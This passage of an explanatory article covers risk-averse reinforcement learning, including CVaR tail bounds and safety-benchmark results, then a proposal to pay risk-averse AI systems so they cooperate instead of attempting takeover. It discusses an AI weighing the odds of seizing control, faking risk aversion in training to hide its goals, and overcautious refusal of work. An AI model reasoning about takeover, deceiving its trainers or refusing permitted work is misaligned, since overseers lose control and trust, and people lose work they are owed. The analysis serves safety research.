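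The trial would also have to count completed tasks, because a robot can avoid falling by not moving. It should include a risk-neutral agent with a lower speed limit. The risk-averse ANYmal was also slower in the simulated obstacle course, so a speed limit might provide some of the same protection without a risk measure.

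## Do risk-averse objectives protect against rare catastrophes?

None of the trials described so far had enough runs to show whether risk aversion prevents rare accidents. The definition of CVaR does imply that a good CVaR limits the probability of a large loss, which partly answers the question.

### What CVaR guarantees

Take losses that are never negative, where higher is worse, and suppose that a policy's average loss over the worst fraction α of episodes is c. Let p be the probability of a loss of L or more, where L is greater than c. This probability must be below α. Otherwise the worst fraction would consist entirely of losses of at least L, and their average couldn't be as low as c. The large losses therefore all lie within the worst fraction, where they contribute at least pL/α to the average. Since that average is c,

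$$P(\text{loss} \ge L) \le \frac{\alpha c}{L}$$

For example, a policy with a CVaR of 25 at the 10% level has at most a 1% chance of losing 250 or more. If the designer knew only that the average loss was 25, that chance could be as high as 10%. No tighter bound follows from c alone, because a policy that loses L with probability αc/L and otherwise loses nothing attains the bound.

The bound still allows catastrophes that are rare enough. A loss 1,000 times as large only has to be 1,000 times as unlikely, because CVaR's dual formula multiplies the weight of any event by at most 1/α, or 20 at the 5% level. Suppose the delivery robot crashes on one short trip in 10,000 instead of one in 50. The table shows how the value of the short route depends on the penalty for a crash, while the long route still returns 5.

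| Return from a crash | Mean, short route | CVaR at 5%, short route |
|---|---|---|
| −200 | 9.98 | 9.58 |
| −2,000 | 9.80 | 5.98 |
| −20,000 | 8.00 | −30 |
| −200,000 | −10 | −390 |

With the original penalty of 200, an agent that maximises CVaR takes the short route, just as a risk-neutral agent does. A firm that makes a million such trips should expect about 100 crashes. The CVaR agent switches to the long route once the crash penalty exceeds 2,490, and the risk-neutral agent switches once it exceeds 49,990, so risk aversion changes the decision only for penalties between those two values.

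The designer would have to set CVaR's risk level below 0.42% to make the agent avoid a crash with a penalty of 200, and a CVaR policy gradient would then learn from fewer than one episode in 200. EVaR and the entropic measure don't have CVaR's fixed cap on how much extra weight a rare outcome can get, but they depend heavily on the estimated crash rate.

### Four kinds of catastrophe

The bound applies to the true distribution of losses and protects people only if the losses measure the harm that matters to them, so the protection depends on the kind of catastrophe.

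| Kind of catastrophe | Example | Protection from CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| In the data, with a penalty | Crashes on an icy bend | Up to 1/α times its normal weight |
| Too rare to have appeared in the data | A brake failure on one trip in a million | None, unless the agent can extrapolate from smaller losses |
| Outside the model | A bridge that the map shows as sound but that has collapsed | None by design |
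| Without a penalty in the reward | Injuries to pedestrians, if the reward counts only damage to the robot | None, and CVaR may increase the danger |

Dangers that haven't appeared in the data are the hardest for a learning algorithm to detect by itself. Davar and colleagues designed their extrapolation method for very rare disasters, but they acknowledge that the worst outcomes may lie outside the range of the data because they haven't happened yet. A designer who knows about such a danger can add it to the simulator with a realistic probability and penalty, so that the agent can learn to avoid it.

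CVaR gives no weight to dangers that the model leaves out, although the margin that a cautious agent keeps for known hazards sometimes covers unknown ones too. Aversion to epistemic uncertainty can help if the agent recognises that a situation is unfamiliar.

Risk aversion can make matters worse when the reward leaves out a harm. Suppose the crash rate is the original 2% and a third route crosses a crowded square. This route always returns 5.5, because the reward doesn't count injuries to pedestrians. The risk-neutral robot takes the short route, which has a mean return of 5.8. The robot that maximises CVaR at 5% takes the route through the square, because its return never varies.

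### Searching for failures

Testing can reveal a failure that training missed, so that the designer can penalise it. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) argues that random testing is too slow at finding rare failures. A tester needs at least 1/ε episodes to be confident that a failure rate is below ε. In the paper's example, a carmaker that considers the harm of one accident greater than the benefit of 100 million miles of faultless driving would have to drive at least 100 million test miles.

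Uesato and colleagues' alternative concentrates the tests on difficult situations:

1. During training, they record the starting conditions of each episode and whether the agent failed. Early versions of the agent fail often, which provides plenty of examples.
2. They train a neural network to predict the probability of failure from the starting conditions and the stage of training.
3. They draw many starting conditions at random, run the finished agent on the one with the highest predicted probability of failure, and repeat this until it fails.

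In a driving simulator, random testing took a median of 1,000 episodes to find a crash, and the adversarial search took 5. For a simulated humanoid that had to stay on its feet, random testing took 110,000 episodes to find a fall and the adversarial search took 33. Across five agents for each task, the median improvement was 198-fold for driving and 3,100-fold for the humanoid. To have a 95% chance of finding even one fall, random testing of the humanoid would have needed more episodes than training had used.

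The same predictor can help estimate how often the agent fails, with importance weights to correct for the harder test conditions. Estimating the humanoid's failure rate to within a factor of three with 95% confidence took 15,000 episodes instead of 510,000. The method also helped choose between 50 versions of the humanoid. Random testing found no failures in 36 of them and so couldn't rank those 36, while the adversarial method identified a version that was more than three times as reliable.

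The search assumes that the finished agent fails in ways related to how its earlier versions failed. It also draws its starting conditions from the simulator, so it can't find a danger that the simulator leaves out. Later work has used similar ideas for other purposes. Greenberg and colleagues' sampler makes training conditions harsher, and Schwarzer and Niekum's method forecasts language model failures too rare for a test to catch. Both depend on the dangers resembling those in the training data.

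### Tail limits on safety benchmarks

Constrained reinforcement learning gives the agent a budget for a separate cost, but the budget usually limits only the average cost. In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) measured the cost of the worst episodes in Safety-Gymnasium, a set of simulated tasks, with a budget of 25 per episode. They ran each trained policy for 100 episodes and averaged the cost of the worst ten. This tail cost is the CVaR at 10%.

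Five standard algorithms had tail costs between 110 and 455 on three navigation tasks, or 4.4 to 18.2 times the budget of 25. The average cost was also over budget in eight of the nine combinations of algorithm and task. The exception was constrained policy optimisation on one task, with an average cost of 19 and a tail cost of 139. Its return was 2.9, while the best algorithms on the same task had returns above 25.

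Tetteh and Fleming then tried four stricter approaches in 38 training runs on two of these tasks:

- The agent learns to predict where it can still avoid violations, and pursues reward only there.
- The agent's state includes its unspent budget, and a penalty replaces the reward once the budget runs out.
- The penalty on cost depends on the worst of the most recent training episodes.
- The agent learns 32 quantiles of the cost of each action, and the penalty applies to the highest ones.

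Stronger penalties reduced the return to almost nothing without making the agents safe. The tail cost on the main task stayed above about 130.

The results were better in locomotion, where simulated bodies had to run without exceeding a speed limit. Here Tetteh and Fleming used OQ-SAC, which adapts the optimistic method of McCarthy and colleagues. It kept the tail cost within the budget in every run on three tasks, and in four of five runs on the fourth. The table compares it with SAC-Lagrangian, a standard algorithm that limits the average cost, on two locomotion tasks and two navigation tasks:

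| Task | OQ-SAC: return | OQ-SAC: tail cost | SAC-Lagrangian: return | SAC-Lagrangian: tail cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah (running) | 2,868 | 0 | 3,255 | 597 |
| Hopper (running) | 877 | 1 | 1,164 | 97 |
| PointGoal2 (navigation) | 4.6 | 358 | −0.2 | 475 |
| PointButton1 (navigation) | 1.2 | 397 | −2.6 | 245 |

The success in locomotion doesn't show that CVaR was necessary. A version of OQ-SAC that penalised average cost also met the tail limit in every run on HalfCheetah and Hopper. SAC-Lagrangian also did so in single runs with an average-cost budget of 10 on HalfCheetah and 5 on Hopper. A stricter limit on average cost can sometimes control the tail.

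Tetteh and Fleming suggest that tail control works when the agent can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and rewarding. In a larger test of single policies, all of OQ-SAC's episodes on HalfCheetah stayed within the budget, but only 7% did on PointButton1. Their explanation is partly true by definition, because a tail cost of at most 25 requires at least 90% of episodes to cost 25 or less. A policy therefore can't combine a safe tail with a high return unless safe, rewarding episodes are common.

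The reason such episodes were so rare in navigation is less clear, but it may be that the hazards lie where the agent has to go. In single runs with one, four and eight hazards, the return stayed near 27 while the tail cost rose from 41 to 82 and then 177. With 16 hazards, the return fell to 7 and the tail cost reached 397. The run with two hazards didn't fit this pattern, as its return was slightly negative and its tail cost was 116.

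Most of the main comparisons used only three training runs, and each tail-cost estimate rests on ten episodes. At least one method controlled the tail on every locomotion task but none did on any navigation task, so some other difference between the two kinds of task may be responsible. Other researchers have reported better results in navigation, but with different measures. McCarthy and colleagues looked at the worst 25% and 50% of episodes on modified tasks, and Gao and colleagues, who constrain an extreme quantile of the cost, report fewer violations than earlier methods. Failure to control the worst tenth of episodes is also only indirect evidence about one-in-a-million disasters.

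### The cost of caution

An agent can sometimes avoid risk by doing nothing. Suppose a robot earns 10 for each delivery and 0 for staying in the depot, but each delivery has a one-in-a-million chance of an accident that costs a million. A delivery is worth 9 on average, but its CVaR at 5% is about −10, so a robot that maximizes CVaR never leaves the depot.

Staying in the depot may be the right decision for a parcel of books. If the parcel contains urgent medicine, the reward should include the harm of not delivering it. With a penalty of 50 for staying in the depot, the same robot would make the delivery. In many simulated tasks, inaction has a perfect CVaR only because the reward doesn't penalize it. Too much caution can also be self-defeating, since an owner whose robot refuses most jobs may raise the risk level or replace the robot with a less cautious one.

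### Risk aversion over resources

An agent may also cause a catastrophe on purpose, because training gave it a goal its designers didn't intend. Aversion to low returns offers little protection if the harmful act doesn't lower the return. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), by Thornley and MacAskill, proposes another kind of risk aversion for this case. Developers would train AI systems to be risk-averse about the resources they control, such as money and computing power, and would pay them for cooperating. The paper's online summary distinguishes this from risk-averse reinforcement learning, where the agent is averse to low scores in training.

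Suppose an AI system believes that it has a 50% chance of seizing control of everything and would otherwise end up with nothing. If it is risk-neutral about resources, people would have to offer it more than half of everything to make cooperation more attractive. Now suppose that it has the utility function u(w) = 1 − e^(−βw) for wealth w in dollars, with β = 0.01. Its utility can never exceed 1, so a probability p of seizing everything is worth about p. If it expects to receive a promised payment x with probability q, it prefers to cooperate when

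$$q\,\big(1 - e^{-\beta x}\big) > p, \qquad \text{or} \qquad x > \frac{1}{\beta} \log \frac{q}{q-p}$$

With p = 50% and q = 51%, a payment of $394 is enough. Forethought converts this to a wage of about 10 cents a day, assuming that the AI discounts future payments at 10% a year. The formula also shows that the argument works only if the AI considers payment more likely than a successful takeover and has something to lose. If an AI earned nothing by cooperating, it would prefer even a small chance of a successful takeover, however risk-averse it was.

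CVaR wouldn't work in place of exponential utility. At the 5% level, a 51% chance of payment and a 50% chance of controlling everything are both worth 0, because the worst 5% of outcomes pay nothing in either case. An agent that maximised CVaR would prefer a 99% chance of stealing 10 dollars to either of these, because that chance is worth 8 dollars.

Very strong exponential risk aversion also leads to petty theft. In the same example, the AI steals the 10 dollars instead of working for a 51% chance of 394 dollars once β is above about 0.07. A much lower β could still be useful. If β is one in a million, the AI is nearly risk-neutral about gambles of 1,000 dollars, but the necessary payment rises to about 3.94 million dollars. Forethought argues that this could be affordable for a very capable system.

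### Can training produce this preference?

Developers can train an AI to be risk-averse using small gambles, but its risk aversion would have to hold when it has a chance to take over. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) trained the language model Qwen3-8B on low-stakes choices and found that its risk aversion carried over only partially to choices with astronomical stakes.

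In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) used a written description of a risk-averse character to train four models with 9 to 31 billion parameters. A frozen copy of each model acted as teacher and answered with the description in view, while the student learned to give the same answers without seeing the description. The training prompts were open-ended decisions without numbered options or stated probabilities.

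The researchers then tested the models on such menus and on versions in other formats, such as hiding the decision inside a larger task. In the changed formats, the best character-trained versions of the two Qwen models took the intended action 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46% to 57% for models trained directly on menus. For the two Gemma models, training on menus worked at least as well as character training. One character-trained Gemma model was too cautious on every question that tested how risk-averse it was. All four models also became more inclined to choose immediate rewards.

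Many of the test questions are easier than they look. One offers a choice between an 86% chance of gaining $28,000 and a 78% chance of gaining $890,000. Under either option, the agent otherwise loses $70,000. At β = 0.01, that loss is so bad that the agent picks the option with the lower chance of it. A model could follow that rule and answer correctly without any sense of the intended utility function. The rule may be enough for the proposal, because developers mainly need the AI to prefer a likely small payment to an unlikely takeover. But choices between imaginary gambles are weak evidence of how a model would act if it had a real opportunity to seize power.

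### Objections

The AI may only be waiting until its abilities grow. A takeover could then become more likely to succeed than people are to keep their promises, and no payment would be enough. Forethought accepts this limit but expects weaker systems to come first, and wants to pay them to reveal their real goals and help with safety research. One commenter objected that payment can only buy work that people can evaluate. Thornley replied that developers could promise a bonus for later, once they can judge the work. With the same probabilities as before and a five-year delay, the promised sum would be about $633.

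Another commenter on *Risk-Averse AIs* preferred AI systems that take risks, because a failed takeover would give people stronger evidence of danger than an AI confessing in return for payment. Thornley replied that this means accepting a real chance that the takeover succeeds. He thought a paid AI could also provide convincing evidence, for example by spending money on its own goals after being told to give it to charity. The commenter still thought people would take a failed takeover much more seriously, but on balance agreed that risk-averse systems would probably be better than risk-neutral ones.

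A more serious problem is that an AI with hidden goals might fake risk aversion in training and abandon it later. Forethought considers this less likely for risk aversion than for other training targets, because the preference is simple, easy to reward accurately and compatible with many different goals. These are reasons to run larger experiments, but they don't show that an AI would stay risk-averse when it had a real chance to take over, which nobody can safely test.

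The preference could also cause harm even if it holds. An AI that is strongly risk-averse about human welfare might refuse instructions that slightly raise the risk of disaster. Forethought describes an extreme case in which the AI might try to drive humanity extinct to rule out a tiny chance of something even worse. It therefore advises against combining this kind of risk aversion with an unrestricted goal of maximising welfare, and recommends that respect for rules and instructions limit any such goal.
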